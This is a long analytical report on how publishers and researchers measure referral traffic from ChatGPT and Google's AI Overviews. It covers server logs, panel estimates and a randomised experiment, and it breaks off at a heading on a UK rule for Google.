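| ChatGPT-User | Fetches pages in response to a user's request | ChatGPT opened the page during a live conversation |
| An ordinary browser | Opens pages for a person | Someone probably visited |

ChatGPT-User requests are evidence that an assistant used a page, even when nobody clicked through to it. Suppose the gardening site's log shows 500 of these requests for its page on weeds, while its analytics software records ten visits from ChatGPT. The page has probably contributed to far more than ten answers.

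Still, 500 requests don't mean that 500 people read something from the page. ChatGPT may have opened the page and not used it, or opened it more than once for the same question. The count can also be too low, because ChatGPT can use text from its search index or answer from training, and neither leaves a live request in the website's log.

Logs can also help explain a sudden drop in traffic. Sébastien Billard, one of the people who noticed the October fall, saw fewer human visits from ChatGPT and fewer ChatGPT-User requests, according to Schwartz. OAI-SearchBot requests rose over the same period. A missing tag can't reduce the number of bot requests, so something else must have changed as well. GPT-6 may have used OpenAI's search index more and fetched fewer pages live. If so, the number of answers that used Billard's pages may not have fallen.

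The names in a log aren't always reliable. Any bot can use the name ChatGPT-User, so a careful site owner checks requests against the internet addresses that OpenAI publishes for its bots. A visit by the AI agent built into ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, can also look like a human one because, according to SearchPilot, Atlas uses the same name as ordinary Chrome.

Server logs are least useful for tracking Google's AI answers. Google builds AI Overviews and AI Mode answers from the same index as its ordinary search results, so a visit from its crawler doesn't show whether anyone has asked a question.

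## How many readers do AI assistants send to publishers?

AI assistants still supply less than 1% of publishers' page views, although page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026). Sites in Chartbeat's network received about 7.2 billion page views in an average week of 2025, so AI platforms together supplied fewer than 72 million of them.

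Estimates for other kinds of website are just as low. *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits*, a pseudonymous blog post (locaihost_data, 2026), reports from Similarweb's figures that chatbots sent 0.52% of visits to the 1,000 most popular websites in September 2026, and that unpaid search results sent 28 times as many. The search consultant Aleyda Solis put the chatbot share at 0.19%, using Semrush's estimates for 40 large US commercial sites in April. In November, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) still described AI referrals as growing but a small share of traffic.

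Most conversations with an AI assistant don't lead to a visit to an outside website. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used ten months of household browsing records and found referrals to outside websites in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through from it during that period. The comparison favors ChatGPT in one way, because a single session can contain several questions. People also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, but the gap persisted when the researchers compared sessions and queries in similar contexts.

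A handful of sites received 95% of ChatGPT's outbound clicks, according to Similarweb data reported by Jarboe (2026) in *AI Search Isn't Replacing Google, It's Layering On Top*.

Some of the visits come from AI agents rather than people. In Solis's data, the payments company Stripe received about 43% of all AI visits to the ten finance sites, mostly on login, authorisation and checkout pages. Solis thinks most of these visits came from agents working through a task.

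### Counting page views and estimating visits

Chartbeat's clients put its code on their pages, and the code reports each page that a reader opens. This directly counts page views on phones and computers across Chartbeat's more than 4,000 client sites in 70 countries. The count doesn't cover other sites, and it measures page views rather than people, so someone who reads five articles adds five page views.

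That second limitation can hide a loss of readers. Total page views in the network fell only 6% from 2024 to 2025, which Chartbeat considers normal after a year with so many elections. But on news and media sites, the share of page views that came from another page on the same site rose from about 38% in 2024 to 41% by late 2025. If that share had risen by the same amount across the whole network, page views from readers arriving from elsewhere would have fallen by about 10%.

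Chartbeat also has a category called dark social, for visits without referrer data that it attributes to emails, apps and instant messages. This category grew from 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* (2026) interprets the growth as a sign that people are sharing articles privately. The category could also include untraced clicks from assistants' apps, and the increase is more than three times all the traffic that Chartbeat attributes to AI.

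Similarweb instead combines the browsing records of its panel with data from partners and public sources, then uses a model to estimate each site's total traffic. This lets it cover websites that have never shared their records. A panel can also show that someone went from ChatGPT to a website even when the link had no tag. The main gap is in apps. According to the marketing agency Salience, Similarweb's 2026 report on generative AI leaves out desktop applications and AI features inside other apps.

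The two companies' estimates of the same trend can differ widely. Similarweb found that ChatGPT referrals grew 52% from September to November 2024 to the same months of 2025, according to Digiday's *The state of AI referral traffic in 2025* (2025). Chartbeat found growth of more than 200% over almost the same period. The companies track different websites, which could explain much of the gap. The tags that OpenAI added in June 2025 could also have raised Chartbeat's count but not Similarweb's.

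Similarweb and Chartbeat also differ on overall news traffic. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that Similarweb's estimate of US visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. Chartbeat still described overall traffic as steady in July 2026, according to the marketing-news site PPC Land. Similarweb's figures start in the month of a US presidential election, so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

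### How accurate are the estimates?

*Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes an academic comparison of Similarweb with Google Analytics on 86 websites, which found statistically significant differences in total visits, unique visitors and time spent per visit. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences, but they could still be too small to matter for many purposes.

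Other tests have measured the errors of tools that estimate search traffic from keywords and rankings rather than from a panel. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026) cites an Ahrefs study of 1,635 sites, in which the typical estimate differed from Google's own records by 49.5% for Ahrefs and 68.4% for Semrush. Ahrefs was testing itself against a competitor, so its lead over Semrush deserves some suspicion, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own error.

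Pagadala also compared two vendors' estimates for a new section of a large telecommunications company's website. One vendor's estimate of monthly visits was 7.5 to 27.1 times the other's. Across twelve sections of the site, the vendors agreed on which of two sections was larger in 60 of 66 pairs, but in only 9 of the 15 pairs where the sections were close in size. The site's real traffic wasn't available, so it's unclear which vendor was more accurate. Estimates like these seem good enough to tell a big site from a small one, but of little use for telling whether a publisher got 10,000 visits or 100,000.

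Sudden changes are a separate problem. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan looked at Similarweb's daily estimates of search clicks to 7,791 popular websites around two outages in May 2024, one at Google and one at Bing. Neither outage produced a clear dip. The outages were short, so the true daily totals may not have fallen by much, but the researchers point to another possible reason. Traffic companies often smooth their estimates, which in simplified form works like this:

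**reported visits = (1 − λ) × actual visits + λ × expected visits**

The expected figure comes from past traffic, and its weight, λ, is between 0 and 1. Suppose a site usually gets 1,000 visits a day from ChatGPT, and a redesign doubles this to 2,000. With λ at 0.6, the reported figure is 0.4 × 2,000 + 0.6 × 1,000, or 1,400, so the doubling looks like a 40% rise. The expected figure then rises over the following weeks, which makes the overnight change look like gradual growth.

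A company may also fill gaps in its data on a small source of traffic with trends from larger ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give the example of using Google's traffic to help estimate DuckDuckGo's. AI referrals are few enough that they could be estimated the same way, and a fall in Google traffic would then lower the estimate for ChatGPT.

### What happened on May 7, 2026

On May 7, 2026, ChatGPT began turning brand names in its answers into prominent links. Until then, its links had mostly been in footnotes or follow-up suggestions. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* compared the week before the change with the week starting May 7, using its panel of desktop users. ChatGPT's referrals to websites rose 157.7%, and referrals to homepages rose 354.7%. The share of referrals that landed on a homepage rose from 26–32% before the change to around 60% afterwards,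 and stayed there until the data ended on May 20.

According to Salience, the homepage share in Similarweb's weekly data for US desktop users had stayed between 24% and 26% for the nine weeks before the jump, so the jump was larger than the usual weekly fluctuation.

Similarweb's panel also doesn't depend on Google Analytics, so the new AI Assistant channel can't explain the increase. This supports seoClarity's view that the brand links caused the rise it saw.

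Homepages got most of the new visits. Suppose ChatGPT had sent 100 visits in the first week, 29 of them to homepages. Similarweb's growth rates turn these into about 258 visits, with 132 to homepages and 126 to other pages. Other pages gained 77%, but about two thirds of the extra visits went to homepages. (The homepage share in this example comes to 51%, so Similarweb's published figures don't fit together perfectly.)

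For a publisher, a visit to the homepage is different from a visit to the article that ChatGPT used. According to Salience, 65% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in May were two or three folders deep in a website, and only 1.7% were homepages. The pages where clicks land are a poor guide to which pages informed the answers.

The usual share of AI visits that land on homepages is uncertain. Solis found that in April, before the change, 57.7% of AI traffic to the 40 commercial sites went to homepages and similar entry pages, about twice Similarweb's figure. Solis's sample covered only the most visited pages of big brands. The jump in May is better evidence than either estimate of the usual share, because it was measured on the same panel one week apart.

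The links were easier to see, so more people clicked them. It is very unlikely that people came to rely on ChatGPT two and a half times as much in a week. Visitors also opened more pages, 4.7 on average instead of 3.8. Chartbeat counts page views, so it would show the same change as growth of about 220%.

Any comparison of ChatGPT traffic before and after May 2026 includes this jump. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) studied whether changing a website's pages to suit AI assistants brought in more visitors from ChatGPT. Engaged visits to the changed pages rose to 2.27 times their earlier level, or 1.83 times when the study excluded a spike in early May.

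Changes at OpenAI can also reduce referrals. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations to some major publishers fell by as much as 90% while their Google rankings stayed stable. A publisher that loses most of its citations will probably lose clicks too, even if its readers use ChatGPT as much as before.

### Pages crawled for each visitor sent back

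Publishers often complain that AI companies take far more from their websites than they give back. The crawl-to-referral ratio measures this as the number of pages a company's bots fetch for each visitor it sends. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began publishing the ratio in 2025. That year Anthropic's ratio reached 500,000 to 1, OpenAI's peaked at 3,700 to 1, and Perplexity's spiked above 700 to 1, according to Digiday.

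These ratios are a poor measure of how many people get information from a website, because they combine pages fetched for training with pages fetched to answer users' questions. Cloudflare found that fetching to answer users' questions grew more than 15-fold in 2025.

Suppose an AI company's bots fetch 10,000 pages from a gardening website for training and 1,000 to answer live questions, and the company sends back 10 visitors. The ratio of pages fetched to visitors sent is 1,100 to 1. If the company then stops collecting training data, the ratio drops to 100 to 1, although nothing has changed for readers or for the website's traffic. If training fetches instead stay the same, live fetches grow to 15,000 and visitors double to 20, the ratio rises to 1,250 to 1. That makes the website look worse off, even though it gets twice as many visitors from the assistant and has probably contributed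 to many more answers.

The visitor count is also unreliable. Cloudflare's ratio appears to depend on referrer headers, which became much rarer on ChatGPT visits after the October bug. A drop like that would raise OpenAI's ratio several-fold even if readers behaved the same. Comparing live fetches with visits would be more informative.

Google is the hardest company to measure because Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search and AI training. Googlebot made 4.5% of requests for web pages in Cloudflare's 2025 data, slightly more than all the AI bots combined.

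### Why Google sends fewer readers

AI assistants are far from replacing the readers that publishers have lost from Google. Google Search supplied 5.8% of page views in Chartbeat's network in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Page views from Google Search had fallen 34% in the year to December, so its share a year earlier was probably close to 9%, about three percentage points higher. If all AI traffic tripled over the same year to just under 1% of page views, it gained less than 0.7 points, under a quarter of what Google Search lost.

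The size of the decline depends on the dates compared. Chartbeat also supplied the figures for more than 2,500 news sites in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. beSpacific's *Global publisher* quotes a comparison that goes back to May 2023. Abu-Fadel's *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (2026) has the most recent figure, which covers hundreds of publishers. The table also shows Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people see on their phones without searching.

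| Period | Google Search | Google Discover | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 to November 2025 | −21% | −18% | beSpacific |
| November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% | −21% | University of Oxford |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% | −16% | Chartbeat |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% | Steeper than a year before | Abu-Fadel; Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* |

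The first two rows together imply that Google Search referrals were about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023 (0.79 ÷ 0.67), so part of the 2025 decline was a return from an election-year peak. The 40% fall is harder to explain that way because it started from July 2025, long after the elections.

Figures for "search" traffic also depend on whether they include Google Discover. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* reported that search supplied 19% of traffic to 565 US and UK news publishers in July 2025, little changed since 2019. That figure included Discover, which had become the main source of visits from Google.

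Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. It fell 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for those with 10,000 to 100,000 and 22% for larger ones. Axios says this happened over two years, but Chartbeat labels the figures as year-over-year changes in its own report. If Axios is right, the 60% fall works out at about 37% a year.

AI summaries are only one possible cause of the decline. A randomised experiment found that AI Overviews reduce clicks, according to PPC Land, and Google extended them to more than 100 countries in October 2024, shortly before the steep falls began. But Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That period starts before ChatGPT existed and about two years before AI Overviews, so some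 of the loss must have had another cause.

People may also be searching less. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*, reports on a paper that linked wider access to ChatGPT's search feature to a 9% drop in traditional searching. Other people get their news from social media, including video. In Southeast Asia, social platforms' share of Chartbeat page views rose from 19% to 26% in the second quarter of 2026, while search's share fell by five percentage points. In Africa, search's share rose from 41% to 48%, according to PPC Land. Because these are shares of page views, search's share can fall just because social traffic grew.

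Interest in news, or in particular publishers, may also be falling. In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues that AI isn't the root cause of publishers' problems, because direct visits and other traffic from people looking for a publisher by name had been shrinking for some time. According to Southern, however, Chartbeat's newer data show direct traffic growing. Some of that growth could be untraced visits from assistants.

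Comparing one quarter with the next does little to show why referrals fell. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK publishers' association's finding that Google Search referrals to eight large publishing groups fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The association projected that page views from Google would halve by the third quarter of 2027. This projection assumes the same percentage loss every quarter for more than two years, but the 7.1% fall could partly reflect a seasonal dip or a quieter period for news.

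A publisher that is losing clicks from Google can narrow down the causes by checking its impressions, the number of times its pages appear in Google's results. If Google has ranked the pages lower, or people are searching for those subjects less, impressions should usually fall along with clicks. If an AI summary is answering the question first, clicks should fall while impressions hold up. On the website in *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, clicks from Google to one group of pages fell by about 25% between late 2025 and 2026, while impressions stayed within their normal range. That fits AI summaries better than lower rankings or less interest, though more ads or videos above the links could have had the same effect.

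## How many clicks do AI summaries in search take away?

AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear, and by about 16% across all Google searches. Both figures come from a randomised experiment with American desktop users in early 2026. Most other estimates compare searches with and without an overview, or clicks before and after overviews were introduced. In either comparison, something other than the overview may have caused the difference.

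### What simple comparisons get wrong

Comparing searches that show an AI Overview with searches that don't probably exaggerates how many clicks the overview takes away. Google is much more likely to summarise an answer for someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound than for someone looking for cheap flights to Lisbon. The first person needs only a number, while the second has to open a website to buy a ticket, so the question about ounces would probably have led to fewer clicks even without an overview.

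Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) compared visits to search results pages with and without an AI summary, using the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. But the two groups of pages came from different kinds of searches. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word and 53% of searches with ten or more words, compared with 8% of searches with one or two words.

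In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the Pew researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later tried to allow for these differences with a statistical model that adjusted for each search's length and wording, and for how readily each person clicks in general. The gap remained, although it narrowed as searches got longer. The model can't remove every difference, since "what year did the Titanic sink" and "what mattress should I buy" have much the same form but very different chances of leading to a click. The researchers say their data can't establish cause and effect.

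Pew also had no copies of the results pages people had seen, so it reran the searches in April. Some overviews will have appeared or disappeared in the meantime, so some searches were mislabelled as having or lacking one. If those errors were random, they made the two groups look more alike than they were, which works against the exaggeration. Rerunning the searches also lowered the measured click rates, because Pew counted a click only if the next page someone visited matched a link on the April results page, and so missed clicks on links that had since dropped off the page. According to PPC Land, Google called the study's method flawed and its searches unrepresentative.

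*AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), a study from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, looked at 150,000 search terms that had an AI Overview in December 2025. The top result for these terms had a clickthrough rate of 7.26% in December 2023, before AI Overviews, and 1.57% in December 2025, a fall of 78%.

Much of that fall had nothing to do with overviews appearing on those searches. For another 150,000 informational search terms, which had no overview, the top result's rate also dropped, from 7.57% to 3.89%. Law therefore assumed that the first group would have fallen by the same proportion without overviews:

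expected rate = 7.26% × (3.89 ÷ 7.57) = 3.73%

The actual rate of 1.57% is 58% below that.

This is a better estimate than 78%, but it assumes that without overviews, clickthrough rates in the first group would have changed as they did in the second. Rates on searches without overviews don't always fall. In Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), which covers 53 brands, they rose from 2.8% in January 2025 to 3.8% in February 2026. The marketing agency suspects this happened because the searches least likely to lead to a click had started to show overviews and so left this group. However, it labelled each search by its most recent results page and applied that label to every earlier month, so searches couldn't change groups. The rate may instead have risen because some of these searches had an overview in early 2025 and later lost it.

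A clickthrough rate can fall even when websites lose no clicks. In Seer's data, the rate for brands cited in overviews fell from 2.52% in September 2025 to 1.21% in October because impressions more than doubled while clicks stayed at about 400,000.

### An experiment that hid the overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided these problems by choosing at random who would see AI Overviews. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and had them install a Chrome browser extension on their desktop computers. The extension recorded their searches and clicks, and it could change how Google's results page looked.

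Many people on the survey platform Prolific use it often, so the researchers wanted to exclude anyone who used their computer mainly for surveys. Participants had to have visited Google at least ten times and at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days, and to have been active on ten of those days. The final sample was 1,065 people, fewer than the roughly 1,500 the researchers had planned for when they registered the study (Agarwal and Sen, 2026, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*).

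For two weeks, 396 of these people used Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 got AI Mode instead of the ordinary results page. Over 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, which means few of them can have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

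The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the group that couldn't see them. This let the researchers compare searches that displayed an overview with searches where one was hidden. The two groups made 70,132 searches, about 42% of which triggered an overview.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an overview** | | |
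| Outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Outside clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

Overviews cut outside clicks by 38% (0.38 versus 0.61) and made zero-click searches 33% more common. These counts exclude clicks on adverts, which were rare and didn't change. They include clicks on links inside the overview, but those made up only about 8% of clicks, according to a later article by Agarwal and Sen.

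The other searches serve as a placebo check because the extension changed nothing on those pages. If the people with hidden overviews were generally more likely to click, they would have clicked more there too. They made only 0.03 more clicks per search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if that difference were real, after subtracting it, overviews would still cut clicks by about a third.

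The table also shows roughly how much Pew's method can mislead. With overviews hidden, searches that would have had one led to 0.61 clicks, against 0.66 for the rest. So Google puts overviews on searches that draw fewer clicks anyway, but in this sample the difference was only 8%. Among people using Google as usual, searches with an overview led to 0.38 clicks and those without one to 0.63. That comparison alone would suggest that overviews cut clicks by 40%, which is very close to the right answer. The bias could be larger for other people or other kinds of search.

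After two weeks, the researchers swapped the two groups. About 60% of participants had kept the extension, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, an interview with Seufert. People who lost their overviews began to click more, and people who got them back began to click less. Because the same people changed their behaviour, this is good evidence that the overviews reduced clicks.

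### Where the clicks disappear

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.32 times with the overview and 0.60 times without it. When the overview was further down, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. But Google decides where each overview goes and may put them at the top for the questions that a summary answers best, so moving an overview down the page wouldn't necessarily restore the lost clicks.

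The highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. When an overview appeared at the top, clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, or about 48%. Ahrefs' figure for top results is higher, at 58%, but the gap is modest given that Ahrefs could not hide overviews from some users for comparison.

Hiding Overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search among people over 37 and 0.18 among younger people. It also had a larger effect on people who said they were comfortable using AI tools. These differences make it hard to say how the result would change in a nationally representative sample. American adults are older on average than the participants, whose average age was 38, which suggests the effect would be larger. But if people on Prolific are more comfortable with AI than most, that would tend to make the national effect smaller.

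Agarwal and Sen revised *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* in June 2026. The new summary reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% increase in zero-click searches (Agarwal, 2026). PPC Land reports the underlying figures: searches with an overview averaged 0.37 clicks and had a zero-click rate of 73%, compared with 0.62 clicks and 54% for searches without one.

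The revision also separates searches by purpose. About 71% were informational, and on these, hiding an overview added 0.26 clicks. Hiding one had no measurable effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy. But those searches were fewer and rarely triggered an overview, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### Satisfaction, and the AI Mode group

At the end of the two weeks, people with and without overviews gave almost identical ratings for satisfaction with Google, quality of information and ease of finding it. Satisfaction averaged about 4 out of 5. If the clicks that overviews save made Google less annoying to use, the group without them should have given lower ratings.

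Agarwal told Seufert that the survey might have missed small gains in convenience because it asked people to look back over two weeks. Someone who saved ten seconds on a search is unlikely to remember it a week later. The ratings were still informative, because people in the AI Mode group rated Google more than a point lower for satisfaction and quality.

AI Mode seems to send even fewer people to outside websites. People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation, including any follow-up questions, as one search, so the number of clicks per question would be even lower.

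The researchers treat this result as exploratory because so many people left the group. Some removed the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google back to a plain list of links. The people who stayed may have been those who seldom wanted to open a website anyway. If so, their existing habits would be mistaken for an effect of AI Mode.

### The loss over all searches

A 38% loss on searches with an overview is a much smaller loss over all searches, because most searches didn't have one. Using the April figures, and assuming that overviews have no effect on other searches, the average number of clicks per search is:

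- with overviews: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525
- without overviews: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622

The difference is 0.097 clicks, or about 16% of the clicks there would have been without overviews. The June figures give the same result.

Two other calculations in the paper give similar results. Across all searches, people who saw overviews averaged 0.52 clicks per search and people who didn't averaged 0.64, a gap of 19%, but that includes the small difference on searches the extension didn't alter. Over the two weeks, people who stayed in the study made about 51 outside clicks with overviews and 60 without, a gap of 15%.

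The loss grows as Google shows more overviews. If they appeared on 60% of searches and had the same effect on each, the overall loss would be about 22%. Google already shows overviews on 53% of informational searches, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*. The loss might therefore be less than 22%, because some of the growth would have to come from other kinds of search, where the experiment found no clear effect.

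These findings may not apply to phones. Chapekis and colleagues point out that an overview on a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", which could make clicks on sources even less likely. The experiment also ended in February, and in May Google changed how it displays links in AI Overviews. Sen thinks the effect could shrink if people learn to scroll past overviews, or grow if ordinary search becomes more like AI Mode.

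### Wikipedia before and after

The experiment measured clicks to any outside website. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect on one large site, Wikipedia, by comparing its language editions. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the US in May 2024, but they weren't yet standard in Germany or France that December, when the study's data end. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. If overviews take visits away from Wikipedia, the English edition should have lost more than the other two.

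The researchers matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions and counted monthly visits from search engines. Monthly visits to the average English article fell by 15.7%, from 4,222 before May 2024 to 3,559 afterwards. Visits to its German version fell by 10.8%, from 624 to 557. English articles therefore lost about 5.5% of their visits relative to German ones (0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945). Relative to French versions, the loss was 4.8%.

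Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month to AI Overviews. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole 15.7% decline to overviews, although most of that decline also occurred on German Wikipedia.

The 5% estimate still depends on the assumption that, without overviews, the English and German editions would have followed the same trend. The researchers found no sign of English falling behind before May 2024. The result remained statistically significant when they allowed the trends to drift apart by up to 40% of the biggest change between the editions before May, which isn't a very wide margin. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a loss of 16.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison language.

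The Wikipedia estimate of 5% is roughly compatible with the experiment's results. It averages over searches with and without an overview, so it is more fairly compared with the experiment's 16% than with its 38%. It also includes readers in countries that didn't have overviews yet. If the whole loss had come from American readers, who make up about 40% of the traffic, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%. The true American figure was probably lower, because Google brought overviews to other countries in the second half of 2024. But overviews were also less common in 2024 than during the experiment, so a smaller loss would be expected.

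AI summaries may help some sites. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, found more comments and more commenters on the discussion site Reddit after exposure to AI Overviews, according to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. They suggest that Reddit gains because overviews cite it often, while ordinary results seldom rank it near the top. But Wikipedia is also among the most cited sites, so being cited often isn't enough to make up for lost clicks.

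Human page views on Wikipedia fell by roughly 8% from 2024 to the same months of 2025, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, attributes this to generative AI and AI search summaries, according to Pew Research Center. The Foundation calculated the figure after correcting its traffic count, because much of the unusually high traffic around May 2025 came from bots disguised as people, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*.

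Bots made more than 88 billion page views on Wikipedia in 2025, so mistaking even a few percent of them for people would noticeably change the human total. The 8% figure is also a simple before-and-after comparison covering visits of every kind, and the Foundation thinks social media is part of the cause. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) describes the loss of page views and of visits from Google as "a structural shift". One of its targets is to keep the fall in page views from Google under 10% by the end of December, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper.

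### Google's reply

Google disputes that AI Overviews have taken much traffic from websites. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that "quality clicks", where the user doesn't quickly go back to Google, had risen slightly. Reid published no figures for either claim.

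Overviews could have reduced clicks to websites even if Google's total stayed stable. As Search Engine Roundtable pointed out, they had launched in the US more than a year before Reid wrote in August 2025. The starting point of the comparison therefore already included some of the loss. The total could also stay level if people searched more while websites got fewer clicks from each search. People would have to make about 18% more searches to offset the overall loss found in the experiment.

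Reid says that people search more because of AI. In the experiment, people who saw overviews made about 98 searches in two weeks, five more than people who didn't. That difference could easily be chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of 18%. Counting each person's clicks over the two weeks is a better test because it includes clicks from any extra searches. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw the overviews made about 16 outside clicks each, compared with 23.5 for people who didn't, so any extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks, at least over two weeks.

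Google's total also covers every kind of website. Reid acknowledges that some sites are losing visits while others, such as forums and video sites, are gaining them. Publishers could therefore lose a large share of their search traffic without the total changing much.

Reid has since argued, in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, that overviews mainly reduce low-value "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page, sees a fact and leaves at once. She expects that someone who wanted to spend five minutes on an article will still read it.

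The June revision tests this claim. If overviews removed mostly worthless clicks, hiding the overviews should bring those clicks back and make the average click worse. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page, and how long they stayed. None of the three differed measurably between the groups. About four in ten clicks led back to the results page either way, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds.

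The test is strong enough to reject an extreme version of Google's claim. Hiding overviews raised clicks from 0.37 to 0.62 per search, so about 40% of the clicks in the group without overviews were additional. If every additional visit had ended within ten seconds, the share of the group's visits ending that quickly would have risen from 18% to about 51%. A milder version is harder to rule out. If 28% of the additional visits had ended that quickly, the share would have risen only to 22%, which could be hard to tell from chance in a study of this size.

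Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else, such as whether visitors go on to buy something. Google may also mean that clicks on links inside overviews are better than other clicks, but the experiment recorded too few clicks on those links to tell. Google could settle much of this by publishing its own data, since it can compare people with and without overviews on a far larger scale.

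### What happens when nobody clicks

In the June figures, AI overviews caused only about a quarter of the zero-click searches in which they appeared. Of every 100 searches that showed an overview, 73 ended without an outside click, compared with 54 of every 100 when the extension hid it. The overview therefore accounted for 19 of the 73.

In the other cases, people may have found the answer in the short extract under an ordinary link, searched again with different words or given up. Pew found that people ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. But Pew counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds, whether they had found what they wanted or been interrupted.

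A zero-click search also doesn't show whether the person read the overview. Browser extensions can record scrolling and how long a page stays open, but someone can look at a paragraph without understanding it, or understand it without believing it. The satisfaction survey doesn't help much, because it measured how people felt about Google, not what they had learned. If an overview recommends a weedkiller that also kills grass, the person with the weedy lawn might believe it, misread it or skip it, and any of these could end in a zero-click search.

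## What do the platforms' own reports show?

Google now tells website owners how often its AI answers showed links to their sites and how many clicks those links got, but not how many people read the answers. It added the click figures on December 1, 2026, two days before a British rule required Google to provide them for answers shown in the UK.

### What Google counts

Google Search Console had long included AI Overviews and AI Mode in its overall search figures, but site owners couldn't separate them from ordinary results. On June 3, Google gave some sites separate reports for AI features in Search and in Discover, according to its *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). The Search report showed impressions by page, country, device and date. By August 31, Google had extended the reports to all sites with enough data, but they still didn't include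 clicks or the searches people had typed, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

A site's impressions can't show how many people read an answer. Suppose someone asks AI Mode five questions about their lawn and sees a link to the same gardening site in every answer. The site gets five impressions from one reader. It gets none from a second person, who reads an AI Overview but never scrolls to the site's link, or from a third, who reads an answer that used the site's advice without citing it. Three people have read answers and the site has five impressions, the same number it would have if five people had each seen one link.

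The total also depends on which part of Google's report the owner looks at. If one of the five answers linked to two of the site's pages, the chart would still show five impressions, but the table of pages would count each page separately and add up to six.

Pooling the reports of many sites would also count some answers several times. A single answer can include pages from several websites, according to PPC Land's *Google finally gives Search Console its own generative AI visibility reports*.

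### The UK's rule for Google

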